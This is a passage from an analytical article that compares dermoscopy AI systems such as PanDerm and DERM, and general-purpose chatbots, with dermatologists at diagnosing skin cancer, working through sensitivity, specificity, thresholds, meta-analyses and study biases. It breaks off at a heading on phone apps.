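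In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) show the same trade-off between sensitivity and specificity in real patients. Before the study, they fixed the threshold at the level that had caught 95% of melanomas in an earlier collection of images. They then ran the algorithm on 603 lesions that dermatologists in New York and New Jersey were about to biopsy for suspected melanoma. It flagged 92 of the 95 melanomas, a sensitivity of 96.8%, but also 318 of the 508 other lesions, a specificity of 37.4%. Its AUC was 0.857, not far below PanDerm's, so most of the difference in specificity between the two systems probably comes from the threshold and the choice of lesions.

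Some of those 318 false alarms were useful, since they included all 22 basal and squamous cell carcinomas in the study. These counted as errors because the algorithm's task was to find melanoma. Flagging them would have been correct in the Lyon study, where the task was to identify malignancy in general.

AI can be more cautious than dermatologists. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) compared an algorithm with dermatologists on lesions suspected of being melanoma at eight German university hospitals. The algorithm had a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of 67.3%, against 73.4% and 82.8% for the dermatologists. PanDerm's high specificity in Lyon thus comes from how that team ran it, and other users could set it differently.

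News reports don't explain how the Lyon team turned PanDerm's output into a benign or malignant answer. If the team took the most probable of the nine categories and checked whether it was benign or malignant, the answer didn't account for the harm of missing a cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PanDerm gives a lesion a 40% probability of being a mole, 35% of being a melanoma and 25% of being a seborrhoeic keratosis. This method would classify the lesion as a mole, and therefore benign, although few doctors would leave a lesion in place if it had a 35% chance of being melanoma.

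### Whether the doctors missed fewer cancers

By the published averages, the average doctor missed more cancers than PanDerm and raised far more false alarms. The formula gives the doctors a sensitivity of 2 × 0.65 − 0.65, or 0.65, which is five points below PanDerm's. This contradicts Dermatology Times, which reports that the doctors had higher sensitivity than the AI, and McNulty, who explains their lower specificity as a trade-off for missing fewer cancers.

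Rounding is too small to explain the conflict. To catch more than 70% of cancers with a specificity of 65%, the doctors would have needed a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Averaging over many tests doesn't explain it either, because the average balanced accuracy is always halfway between the average sensitivity and the average specificity. The figures could be medians, which don't follow that rule, they could describe different groups of doctors, or one of them could be a mistake.

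The doctors' nine-way score of 65.9% gives another reason for doubt. A doctor who picks the right category has normally also classified the lesion correctly as benign or malignant, so at least 65.9% of the benign-malignant answers should be correct. With a sensitivity and specificity of 65% each, only 65% would be, whatever the mix of lesions. Even allowing for rounding, almost every wrong diagnosis would have to confuse a benign lesion with a malignant one. It is hard to believe that doctors hardly ever mistook a mole for a seborrhoeic keratosis or one cancer for another.

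One exception is the category that combines squamous cell carcinoma with actinic keratosis, which isn't yet an invasive cancer. If the team counted actinic keratoses as benign but the category as malignant, a correct answer could be scored as a false alarm. This would have lowered PanDerm's specificity too, but that was still 94%, so the scoring probably explains little.

More likely, the doctors' benign-malignant figures came from a separate question, such as how suspicious the lesion looked or whether to remove it. A doctor could then correctly diagnose a benign lesion and still prefer to remove it. If PanDerm's figures came from its diagnoses and the doctors' from a question about removal, the comparison would be unfair to the doctors.

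The figures from other studies also make the Lyon average look low. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, cite a meta-analysis of 100 studies of melanoma diagnosis with these results:

| Readers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced dermatologists | 85.7% | 81.3% | 0.84 |
| Inexperienced dermatologists | 78.0% | 69.5% | 0.74 |
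| Primary care physicians | 49.5% | 91.3% | 0.70 |

All three groups had a higher balanced accuracy than the Lyon doctors' 0.65. TODIV's difficult lesions and the wider range of cancers could each explain some of the gap. The primary care physicians missed half the melanomas while clearing nine in ten of the other lesions, which suggests that inexperienced doctors don't always err on the side of caution.

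The claim about the Lyon experts may well be true even if the claim about doctors in general is not. The experts' sensitivity could have been well above both the doctors' average of 65% and PanDerm's 70%. But the researchers say that image-only PanDerm had the highest balanced accuracy, which limits how high the experts' specificity could have been. If the experts caught 85% of cancers, for example, they must have correctly identified fewer than 79% of benign lesions, because 79% would have given them the same balanced accuracy as PanDerm, 0.82.

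The bell-curve estimate gives PanDerm a sensitivity of about 86% at that specificity. In this example, the experts would have caught more cancers only because they called more lesions malignant, and PanDerm could have done the same with a lower threshold. Settling the question would require the experts' actual sensitivity and specificity, and PanDerm's sensitivity at the same specificity.

### What a positive result is worth

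Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a reader is right about lesions whose diagnosis is already known. A patient whose lesion is called malignant needs to know how likely it is to be cancer. This probability is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on the proportion of lesions that are malignant.

The next table covers two sets of 1,000 lesions, one with 100 cancers and the other with 20. The doctors' row uses the disputed 65% for both sensitivity and specificity. The Lyon experts' figures are missing, so the last row uses those for experienced dermatologists in the meta-analysis. These figures are for melanoma alone and come from different lesions, so the row is only a rough guide to how experts might compare.

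| | Missed, of 100 cancers | False alarms | Positive results that are cancer | Missed, of 20 cancers | False alarms | Positive results that are cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only PanDerm | 30 | 54 | 56% | 6 | 59 | 19% |
| Average Lyon doctor | 35 | 315 | 17% | 7 | 343 | 4% |
| Experienced dermatologists elsewhere | 14 | 168 | 34% | 3 | 183 | 9% |

More than half of PanDerm's positive results are correct when there are 100 cancers, but fewer than one in five are correct when there are 20. The share drops because there are fewer cancers to find while the benign lesions still produce nearly 60 false alarms, not because PanDerm performs worse.

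A benign result also seems to become more trustworthy. Among the lesions PanDerm classifies as benign, about one in 29 is a cancer in the first group and one in 155 in the second. This can make a system look safer than it is. PanDerm still misses 30% of cancers in both groups, so a patient who has one is just as likely to be falsely reassured in either group.

These calculations keep sensitivity and specificity fixed, but both can change with the patients. At the single threshold that Marchetti and colleagues used, specificity was 46% in patients under 65 and 24% in older patients, and 50% for lesions up to 6 mm across and 17% for larger ones. A clinic with many older patients would therefore get more false alarms from the same algorithm at the same threshold. A clinic that examines many plainly harmless spots would probably see a higher specificity than a study of lesions that had already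 worried a dermatologist.

### Choosing between the two questions

PanDerm could beat the experts at telling benign from malignant lesions but trail them at choosing among nine diagnostic categories, because many wrong diagnoses are still right about whether the lesion is malignant. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 lesions are malignant. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%, PanDerm would miss 90 cancers and raise 42 false alarms, for 132 errors. Its nine-way accuracy of 72.2% means 278 wrong diagnoses, so the other 146 would be confusions between two benign lesions or two malignant ones. The experts would make 258 wrong diagnoses, but if more than 132 of those mistook a malignant lesion for a benign one or the reverse, PanDerm would still be right more often about malignancy.

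McNulty quotes the researchers' conclusion that "performance depended on the metric considered". They made nine-way accuracy their main measure, and there is a good case for it, because the next step depends on the specific diagnosis and a label of "malignant" isn't enough to choose it. As Pham and colleagues explain, surgeons usually excise a suspected melanoma, then use its thickness under the microscope to decide how much more skin to remove. A basal or squamous cell carcinoma may need surgery, a cream, destruction of the tumour or just observation, depending on its type, depth and position.

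Telling benign from malignant lesions matters more to the decision to biopsy than the exact diagnosis does, since a doctor who confuses one cancer with another will still order the biopsy. In his talk for HMP Global Learning Network, Thomas said the purpose of dermoscopy is to find out which lesions to excise and which to leave. By that description, the measure on which PanDerm did better is closer to the purpose of dermoscopy than the measure on which the experts did better.

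Deciding whether to discharge a patient requires a slightly different division from benign and malignant. In his own test of AI models, Lynch classed lesions as safe or not safe to discharge, and counted actinic keratoses as not safe, along with the cancers, because they can also need treatment. Neither Lyon measure includes a doctor's third option, which is to recheck a doubtful lesion later.

Whether a doctor is right to accept many false alarms depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to do a needless biopsy. If one missed cancer is as bad as R needless biopsies, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of cancer exceeds

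1 / (1 + R)

Marchetti and colleagues considered probabilities between 2% and 20% reasonable thresholds for a melanoma biopsy. A threshold of 5% means that one missed melanoma is as bad as 19 needless biopsies. At its error rates in the Lyon study, PanDerm would miss 30 of 100 cancers among 1,000 lesions and cause 54 needless biopsies. By the 5% standard, those errors would be as harmful as 624 needless biopsies (30 × 19 + 54). Lowering PanDerm's threshold until it caught 90% of cancers would reduce the total to 460, despite five times as many false alarms. This supports the doctors' argument for caution and suggests that PanDerm's threshold was too high for such patients.

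The answer reverses when cancer is rarer. With 20 cancers among the 1,000 lesions, the Lyon setting would cause harm equal to 173 needless biopsies and the more cautious one 332, because the extra false alarms would outweigh the benefit of finding four more cancers. Caution also helps only if it catches enough cancers. In the group with 100 cancers, the average Lyon doctor, at the disputed 65% for both measures, would do harm equal to 980 needless biopsies, compared with 900 for removing all 1,000 lesions.

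Balanced accuracy also sets how many false alarms count as much as one missed cancer, and that number depends on the mix of cases in the test, not on the harm to patients. With 100 cancers and 900 benign lesions, one missed cancer lowers balanced accuracy as much as nine false alarms do. With 20 cancers and 980 benign lesions the number is 49, and with equal numbers of each it is one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to 32 measures, recommends checking whether a measure properly accounts for the consequences of wrong answers or is purely statistical. AUC doesn't set such a ratio, which makes it useful for comparing models, but it gives weight to thresholds that no clinic would use and doesn't show which one a clinic should choose.

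All these measures treat cancers as equally serious, so PanDerm's 70% sensitivity in the Lyon figures would be the same whether it had missed mainly slow-growing basal cell carcinomas or mainly melanomas. Marchetti and colleagues, by contrast, left basal and squamous cell carcinomas out of their calculation of harm because finding one is worth less than finding a melanoma but more than removing a mole. Acral cancers appear to be overrepresented among the cancers PanDerm missed, which is worrying because some of them may have been melanomas. A count of the missed cancers by diagnosis would show how dangerous PanDerm's errors were.

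## Checking the result against studies in clinics

The doctors and AI systems in the Lyon study all worked from stored images. Prospective studies come closer to practice because they test doctors and AI systems on patients in a clinic, but most of these studies cover only melanoma.

### What the pooled figures show

The main summary of this evidence appeared in March 2026, ten weeks before the Lyon study and in the same journal. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, pooled 11 prospective studies, each with at least 20 confirmed melanomas. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

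| | AI alone | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.9% (63.6 to 94.5) | 78.6% (67.5 to 88.1) |
| Specificity | 75.6% (64.5 to 85.6) | 75.3% (63.3 to 84.3) |
| Balanced accuracy | 78.3% (72.0 to 84.1) | 77.4% (70.8 to 83.6) |
| Accuracy | 73.3% (65.4 to 80.0) | 75.3% (67.6 to 82.3) |

The researchers write that the pooled figures all favoured AI, but the dermatologists' accuracy was two points higher. None of the differences was statistically significant. With intervals this wide, a real gap of ten points in sensitivity could easily have gone undetected.

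The pooled results are weak evidence because they mostly compare AI systems and dermatologists who saw different patients. Nine studies supplied figures for dermatologists and five for AI, but only three supplied both. An AI system tested on obvious melanomas can score higher than dermatologists tested on subtle ones, even if it is no better at diagnosis.

In the study by Heinlein and colleagues, the algorithm caught far more melanomas than the dermatologists did, but the meta-analysis includes only the dermatologists' result because the team ran the algorithm on the images afterwards.

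The AI average also depends heavily on one system. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues gave ten AI results equal weight, and four of them came from DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), which British hospitals use to sort suspected skin cancers. The published averages imply a mean sensitivity of about 98% for those four results and 69.5% for the other six. Without DERM, the dermatologists would lead the AI average by nine percentage points on sensitivity and trail it by three to four on specificity.

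A second meta-analysis, from July 2026, used the same studies except the one that had supplied the DERM results. Diao, Zhu and Tang (2026), in *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, first pooled every result and then kept only one per study for each side:

| | AI sensitivity | AI specificity | Dermoscopy sensitivity | Dermoscopy specificity |
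|---|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 75.7% | 85.9% | 77.3% | 79.3% |
| One result per study | 85.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% | 77.9% |

AI's specificity went from almost seven points ahead to almost five behind, although no new patients had entered the analysis.

Much of the variation between AI systems comes from their thresholds. At one extreme, an algorithm found 16.4% of melanomas with a specificity of 98.3%. At the other, the algorithm that Marchetti and colleagues tested found almost every melanoma but also flagged most other lesions. Averaging their results would not describe either algorithm. Diao and colleagues attribute nearly all the variation to thresholds because sensitivity and false alarms were perfectly correlated, but six results are too few to establish that. In one study, an algorithm beat another on both measures in the same patients. A difference in thresholds can't explain that,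 though the gap was small enough to be chance.

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues also found a high risk of bias in many of the studies. Nine of the 11 enrolled only lesions that were pigmented, melanocytic or already suspected of being melanoma, which leaves out many of the harmless spots seen in a clinic. Nine studies classified lesions only as melanoma or not. One counted a patient as correctly diagnosed if the doctor found any melanoma, even when the doctor misjudged the patient's other lesions, and another treated a decision to cut a lesion out as a diagnosis of melanoma. Nine don't report whether the pathologists knew the dermatologist's opinion, which could have influenced how they read the tissue.

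Every AI system in the meta-analysis was a CNN, so the meta-analysis does not show how a foundation model like PanDerm would perform in a clinic.

### Tests on the same patients

The three studies with results for both sides are more informative. MacLellan, Price and colleagues (2021), in *The use of noninvasive imaging techniques in the diagnosis of melanoma*, recruited 184 patients from a Canadian clinic and removed every lesion they tested. Winkler and colleagues (2023) studied 188 patients at two German centres. Menzies, Sinz and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence*, ran a trial at two referral centres in Australia and Austria. The meta-analysis gives these figures for melanoma:

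| Study | Doctors or AI system | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacLellan, 59 melanomas | Dermatologists | 96.6% | 29.3% |
| | Moleanalyzer Pro | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| | Tuebinger | 83.1% | 75.3% |
| Winkler, 38 melanomas | Dermatologists | 84.2% | 72.1% |
| | Moleanalyzer Pro | 81.6% | 88.9% |
| Menzies, 55 melanomas | Specialists | 61.8% | 85.5% |
| | Seven-class algorithm | 50.9% | 94.0% |
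| | ISIC algorithm | 16.4% | 98.3% |

The AI systems had higher specificity and lower sensitivity every time. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues call the sensitivities comparable, but their discussion omits the ISIC algorithm's sensitivity of 16.4%. That figure appears only as the bottom of the range for AI, and by elimination it must belong to this algorithm.

Winkler's comparison is the cleanest of the three. The team followed up benign-looking lesions instead of removing them all, so the specificity doesn't rest only on lesions suspicious enough to remove. In counts, the CNN found 31 of the 38 melanomas and raised 21 false alarms, while the dermatologists found 32 and raised 53. Avoiding 32 false alarms while missing one more melanoma is a good result for the CNN, but with only 38 melanomas, the true difference in sensitivity could be much larger or could favor the CNN.

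The gap in the Canadian study is harder to interpret, because the bedside dermatologists were scored on whether they would remove the lesion, and a careful doctor removes many lesions that are probably harmless. Another dermatologist, who judged the lesions remotely, had a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 82.6%, almost the same as Moleanalyzer Pro's. Most of the AI's apparent advantage in specificity may therefore come from comparing a diagnosis with a decision to operate. The bedside dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 0.63, close to the 0.65 of the Lyon doctors, which is consistent with the suspicion that the Lyon figure also came from a question about removal.

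### Specialists, novices and seven diagnoses

The trial by Menzies and colleagues is the clinical study most similar to the Lyon study. It required a choice among seven diagnoses, and it is the only study in the March meta-analysis that reports results for experienced and inexperienced doctors separately. Two of the Lyon authors, Tschandl and Kittler, also took part in the trial.

The specialists held a qualification in diagnosing and managing pigmented lesions. The novices were junior doctors or trainees in dermatology with some experience of such lesions, so they were probably more skilled than the beginners in Lyon. The meta-analysis lists five specialists and 18 novices. The AI systems ran on mobile phones with a simple optical attachment. One was a new algorithm for the seven diagnoses, and the other was an ISIC algorithm that had already been tested in a large online reader study.

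The diagnostic part of the trial covered 172 suspicious pigmented lesions on 124 patients. All the lesions were due for removal or biopsy, so pathologists could check every answer, and 84 proved malignant. The table shows how many percentage points each algorithm's accuracy was above or below the doctors', with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Compared with specialists | Compared with novices |
|---|---|---|
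| Seven-class algorithm | +1.2 (−6.9 to 9.2) | +21.5 (13.1 to 30.0) |
| ISIC algorithm | −11.6 (−20.3 to −3.0) | +8.7 (−0.5 to 18.0) |

The better algorithm matched the specialists and easily beat the novices. Similarly, in Lyon, image-only PanDerm came close to the experts and beat the less experienced doctors. The specialists outscored the novices by about 20 points, compared with a 15-point gap between the most and least experienced groups in Lyon. The abstract describes the ISIC algorithm as significantly better than the novices, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

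The ISIC algorithm had done better than people in experiments, but in the clinic it fell almost 12 points short of the specialists, so an advantage in a reader study may not carry over to practice. The specialists may have done better partly because they could examine the patient. But the lesions, cameras and doctors also differed from those in the online study, so the trial can't show how much the examination contributed.

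A second part of the trial tested decisions rather than diagnoses, with a choice between dismissing a lesion, biopsying it or checking it again in three months. It covered 5,696 pigmented lesions from the whole bodies of 66 high-risk patients. Only 18 of the lesions were malignant, so dismissing every lesion would have been right 99.7% of the time, and even a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy matters.

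Menzies and colleagues scored the decisions in two ways. When they counted monitoring as dismissal, the best management version of the seven-class algorithm was 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the specialists, or about 28 lesions in 5,696. When they credited monitoring a malignant lesion as if it were a biopsy, the algorithm was 0.4 points less accurate. Compared with the novices, it was 0.4 points less accurate under the first method and 0.4 points more accurate under the second.

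In *Skin cancer diagnoses using AI*, MedUni Vienna's press statement about the trial, Kittler said that the AI tended to recommend removing more benign lesions than experts would. On suspicious lesions, the same technology had produced fewer false alarms for melanoma than the specialists. A system with high specificity on lesions that doctors have already picked out may therefore still recommend unnecessary removals when it assesses every mole on a patient's body. The trial included 18 cancers, too few to show whether the AI or the specialists would miss more.

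A later Australian trial, SMARTI, may show the same problem. According to the limbic, a medical news site, 31% of the biopsied lesions were benign with the AI tool, compared with 21% with dermatologists alone, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.12). In seven of the benign biopsies, the dermatologist had advised leaving or monitoring the lesion, but the AI tool had classed it as uncertain or malignant and the patient chose the biopsy.

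### The DERM system near Manchester

A larger study, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), covers several kinds of skin cancer. It followed the first three months of DERM's use at a dermatology department in the Manchester area, starting in November 2024. DERM assessed 1,230 lesions in patients whom general practitioners had referred with suspected skin cancer.

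For 711 of these, the patient went straight to a dermatologist in person. For the remaining 519, another dermatologist first reviewed the images, because DERM had proposed a discharge or the images were too poor for it to analyse.

The published accuracy figures come only from biopsied lesions, with 353 used for sensitivity and specificity and 318 for the exact diagnosis. Working back from the percentages gives 148 cancers and 205 benign lesions among the 353.

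| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 21% | 61% |
| Cancers recognised, of 148 | 141 | 131 |
| False alarms, of 205 benign lesions | 162 | 80 |
| Exact diagnosis correct, of 318 | 28.6% | 61.6% |

Earnshaw and colleagues counted only the first diagnosis on the request form. The dermatologists put a benign diagnosis such as "mole" first for 17 cancers, but they were still worried enough to order biopsies. The dermatologists could also see DERM's diagnosis before giving their own, so the two columns are not independent.

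### Why biopsied lesions give a low specificity

When the doctor and the AI system both classify a lesion as benign, nobody biopsies it, so a study limited to biopsied lesions leaves out that correct answer. The benign lesions it does include all looked suspicious to somebody.

At the Manchester-area hospital, about 669 more lesions had a diagnosis from DERM but no biopsy. DERM had apparently proposed discharge for 276 of them and sent the other 393 to the clinic. If none of the 669 was a cancer, a rough recount that includes them raises DERM's specificity from 21% to about 36% and the dermatologists' from 61% to about 91%.

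The first figure is probably a little low, because DERM labelled some of the 393 as actinic keratosis, which the researchers appear to have counted as not cancer. The second favours the dermatologists, because they decided which lesions needed no biopsy. Sensitivity is biased upward, because a cancer that nobody suspected would not appear in the figures.

The four DERM results in the March meta-analysis included lesions without a biopsy, and their specificity averaged about 71%. Melanoma was their only target, so the figure isn't directly comparable, but it too suggests that 21% greatly understates the share of harmless lesions DERM can clear.

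Charles Sturt University's *AI no match for skin cancer specialists in detecting melanomas* (September 2026) reports that dermatologists correctly identified almost 97% of melanomas and an AI body-mapping system about 81%. The researchers reviewed two years of records from one practice in Port Macquarie, Australia, covering 490 lesions on 332 patients. This result has a related weakness, because if a dermatologist there had dismissed a melanoma as harmless, the records might contain no pathology report to reveal the mistake.

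The university's announcement doesn't give the specificity for either side, so the AI system may just have had a stricter threshold for calling a lesion suspicious. It also doesn't give the number of melanomas. The result adds little to the prospective comparisons.

### Why a cautious system names lesions poorly

DERM scored low on exact diagnoses largely because of its purpose. Earnshaw and colleagues give the example of a lesion with a 95% chance of being a mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma. A system designed to miss very few cancers may report it as a melanoma. This is safe for sorting referrals, but the diagnosis would be wrong for 19 out of 20 such lesions.

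The choice of lesions made this worse. Lesions that DERM proposed for discharge went to remote review, so almost all of the 318 in the naming test were ones it had not proposed for discharge. About 174 of these were not cancer, and any that DERM had labelled as cancer were therefore errors. The general practitioners, who also refer patients to rule out cancer, had named 22.5% correctly.

Earnshaw and colleagues also tried a more lenient score that accepted any diagnosis from the right family of lesions, so calling a mole a melanoma counted as correct. By this measure, DERM was right about 51% of the time and the dermatologists 75.5%, so caution doesn't explain all of DERM's errors. The researchers suspect that the hospital's images were of lower quality than those in DERM's training data.

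The 28.6% shows that doctors should read little into DERM's label. It doesn't measure how well the underlying network could name lesions if DERM reported the most probable diagnosis instead.

DERM missed some cancers despite its high sensitivity. Among the lesions it had called benign, doctors found one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas, which they would have missed without the remote review. DERM labelled three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratoses, but those patients saw a dermatologist anyway. Doctors biopsied only 35 of the roughly 311 lesions that DERM had proposed to discharge, so the rest could have included other cancers.

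### Which Lyon findings the clinic studies support

The best-supported finding is that a good AI system beats inexperienced doctors at naming lesions and comes close to experts. The trial in Australia and Austria found the same with patients in the clinic, different doctors and a different algorithm. But it was one trial with five specialists, and it excluded unpigmented lesions and patients with darker skin.

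No existing clinic study can confirm the experts' two-point lead over PanDerm. The trial's confidence interval for the difference between the seven-class algorithm and the specialists extended about eight points either way. Narrowing it to two points either way would take roughly 2,800 lesions instead of 172, assuming similar patients and doctors.

All three direct comparisons support PanDerm's high specificity and the claim that experienced doctors miss fewer cancers. But Heinlein's algorithm and DERM flagged more lesions, which reversed both results. The clinic studies therefore support the Lyon pattern only for systems with similarly strict thresholds. The trial's whole-body results also suggest that even a system with high specificity can recommend too many removals when most lesions are harmless.

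The Lyon CNN's last place does not mean that CNNs in general perform poorly. Winkler's CNN had a higher balanced accuracy than the dermatologists (0.85 against 0.78), and the seven-class algorithm, also built from CNNs, matched specialists at a task much like the one in Lyon. The ISIC algorithm did far worse than the seven-class algorithm on the same patients, so performance depends more on the particular network than on whether it is a CNN.

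Two other Lyon findings remain untested in clinics. None of these studies compared PanDerm's performance with and without clinical photographs, so they can't show whether the extra images would worsen it there too. They also didn't test PanDerm's apparent weakness with cancers of the hands and feet. The Manchester-area hospital, for instance, didn't use DERM for lesions on the palms or soles.

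## Testing general-purpose chatbots and phone apps

The Lyon team tested three AI systems, all trained on skin images. It did not test general-purpose chatbots or phone apps, which someone worried about a mole is more likely to use at home.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a network that learns mainly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Recent models are multimodal, meaning they also accept images. They can discuss a photograph of almost anything, but their makers may never have trained them specifically to tell a melanoma from a mole.

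### Two chatbots against a ten-year-old CNN

In October 2026, Lynch tested two of the most capable models then available, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. He drew 200 lesions from the public collection MILK10k, all with diagnoses confirmed by histopathology. For each lesion, he gave the models a close-up and a dermoscopic image but no patient details, and they had to choose one of six diagnoses or answer "unsure".

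For comparison he used Inception v3, a CNN that Google published in 2015. He started from a version trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it for about 20 minutes on 68,011 images from ISIC's archive. Before training, he removed the test lesions and every other picture of the same lesions or patients. The table shows how many lesions each model named correctly:

| Diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
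|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 | 85 | 125 |

The CNN led both chatbots by about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 10, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. When Lynch also accepted a second choice, the CNN was right on 173 lesions, GPT-6 Astra on 134 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 138. On melanoma alone, the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and all three recognised fewer than half of the melanomas.

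Most of the CNN's lead came from harmless lesions. It correctly diagnosed 63 of the 100 moles and seborrhoeic keratoses, compared with 29 for GPT-6 Astra and 39 for Claude Fable 5.1. Of the 100 cancers and actinic keratoses, it correctly diagnosed 62 and GPT-6 Astra 55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Each chatbot overused one diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra labelled 75 lesions as basal cell carcinoma, three times the true number. It therefore identified every real case, but the 50 lesions it mislabelled included 14 of the 30 melanomas. Claude Fable 5.1 labelled 53 lesions as actinic keratosis when only 20 were. The CNN made different errors on melanoma, missing 17 and labelling eight of them as moles and six as seborrhoeic keratoses.

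The CNN's mistakes on melanoma could therefore be more dangerous, since mistaking a melanoma for a basal cell carcinoma would probably still lead to a biopsy. The CNN's first choice was a harmless diagnosis for 14 melanomas, compared with at most eight for GPT-6 Astra. But the first choice alone does not determine what happens to the patient. Lynch separately asked the chatbots whether each lesion could be safely discharged, and he set a threshold for the CNN, so the CNN could still flag a lesion it had labelled a mole.

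Both chatbots received the same single prompt at default settings, and they might have scored better with different wording or a few labelled examples. No dermatologists took the test, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots were worse than doctors. The lesions may have been hard for everyone to diagnose, because a doctor had been worried enough to biopsy even the harmless ones.

The CNN's training images also gave it an advantage. They came from the ISIC archive, which includes MILK10k, so some may have been taken in the same hospitals and with the same cameras as the test images. Other CNNs trained on ISIC images have lost much of their accuracy on a new collection, and this one might too. The chatbots had no comparable preparation, although MILK10k has been public since 2025 and their training data could have included some of its images.

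General-purpose models can also do worse on unfamiliar cases. gentic.news describes a study by Roy Jiang, Hyunjae Kim, Zhenyue Qin and others that tested five multimodal models on 5,811 hospital cases. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, listed the right diagnosis in its top three for 42.25% of public benchmark cases but only 24.65% of the hospital cases. Adding clinical information raised the hospital figure to 38.93%, though errors in that information could easily mislead the models. The hospital cases may have been harder than the benchmark cases. They also covered dermatology in general, so the drop could be larger or smaller for skin cancer.

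### Chatbots and patients' own photographs

Lynch's models were given dermoscopic images, which few people can take at home. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) used photographs that patients had taken themselves, drawn from SCIN, a public collection of skin complaints. SCIN's makers recruited contributors through web-search advertisements. Up to three US dermatologists had reviewed each case from the photographs, and each had listed up to three possible diagnoses.

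The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini, all cheap or mid-priced models. They used a leave-one-out design, setting aside one dermatologist's answer for each case and using the other two dermatologists' answers as the reference. They scored the set-aside dermatologist and the models against that reference, allowing each model only as many diagnoses as that dermatologist had listed. They repeated this for each of the three dermatologists.

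In 318 cases, all three dermatologists had judged the photographs good enough to diagnose. But the public data combine their diagnoses in a single list, without showing who gave which. Dolphin and Knowles worked this out from the confidence ratings, since each dermatologist had listed diagnoses from most to least confident. For example, a list with ratings of 5, 3, 4, 2 and 5 splits into 5 and 3, then 4 and 2, then 5, because whenever the rating rises, the next diagnosis must come from a new dermatologist.

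The method produced a usable split for only 78 of the 318 cases, so the comparison with dermatologists includes only those 78. These cases were also harder than the rest, because the method tended to discard cases that dermatologists found easy. If three dermatologists each gave one diagnosis with full confidence, the ratings would never rise and the method would fail.

The table shows how often each set-aside dermatologist or model, using the photographs alone, agreed with the other two dermatologists:

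| Measure of agreement | Dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis that at least one of the two listed | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First choice that at least one of the two listed | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis that both listed | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| First choice that matched the pair's combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

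Gemini matched the dermatologists on the two strictest measures and trailed them by three to six points on the others. Because there were so few cases, each score has a margin of error of six to ten points, so Gemini could be somewhat better than a dermatologist or clearly worse. The strict measures also make differences harder to see. On the third measure, nobody could score on a case where the two reference dermatologists had no diagnosis in common.

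Dolphin and Knowles regard their results as a lower bound on what AI can do, because they left out the most expensive models. They may be right, but the best of the three models they tested, Gemini, was also the cheapest, at less than half a US cent per case.

Adding patient details such as age, symptoms and body site raised Claude's scores on all four measures and lowered Gemini's on all four, by 3.5 to 4.5 points. These changes are small for a test of this size. Still, Gemini's drop makes it more plausible that patient details, as well as distant photographs, contributed to multimodal PanDerm's lower score in Lyon.

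The models' confidence was little help in spotting doubtful answers. Across the 318 cases, their average confidence in their first choice was just over 4 out of 5 and hardly varied with the dermatologists' certainty. Only 47% of the diagnoses that GPT-4o-mini gave the maximum rating of 5 appeared on any dermatologist's list. Lynch found that a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, was 95% confident that an invasive melanoma with little pigment was a basal cell carcinoma.

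### Why agreeing with dermatologists is not the same as being right

SCIN has only dermatologists' opinions, with no biopsy results to check them against. If a pink melanoma looks like eczema in a phone photograph and both reference dermatologists call it eczema, a model that also says eczema gets full marks, and a model that recognises the melanoma gets no credit. Cino and colleagues found such shared mistakes in real images.

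Agreement can also be low without a serious mistake. SCIN's 370 categories separate ringworm of the body from the same infection on the feet or in the groin. A model that recognises the infection but picks the wrong site scores nothing on most of the measures. Claude lost further points because the researchers' software could not match the wording of about a tenth of its diagnoses to any category. The researchers estimate that this lowered its score on the strictest measure by about five points.

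The dermatologists' own 28.6% therefore means that one dermatologist's first choice seldom matched the combined first choice of two others on a set of difficult photographs, not that they misdiagnosed 71.4% of the cases. The benchmark shows that a cheap chatbot can come close to that level of agreement. It gives little evidence about skin cancer, because SCIN covers many kinds of skin complaints, including many rashes and infections.

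### Ten phone apps

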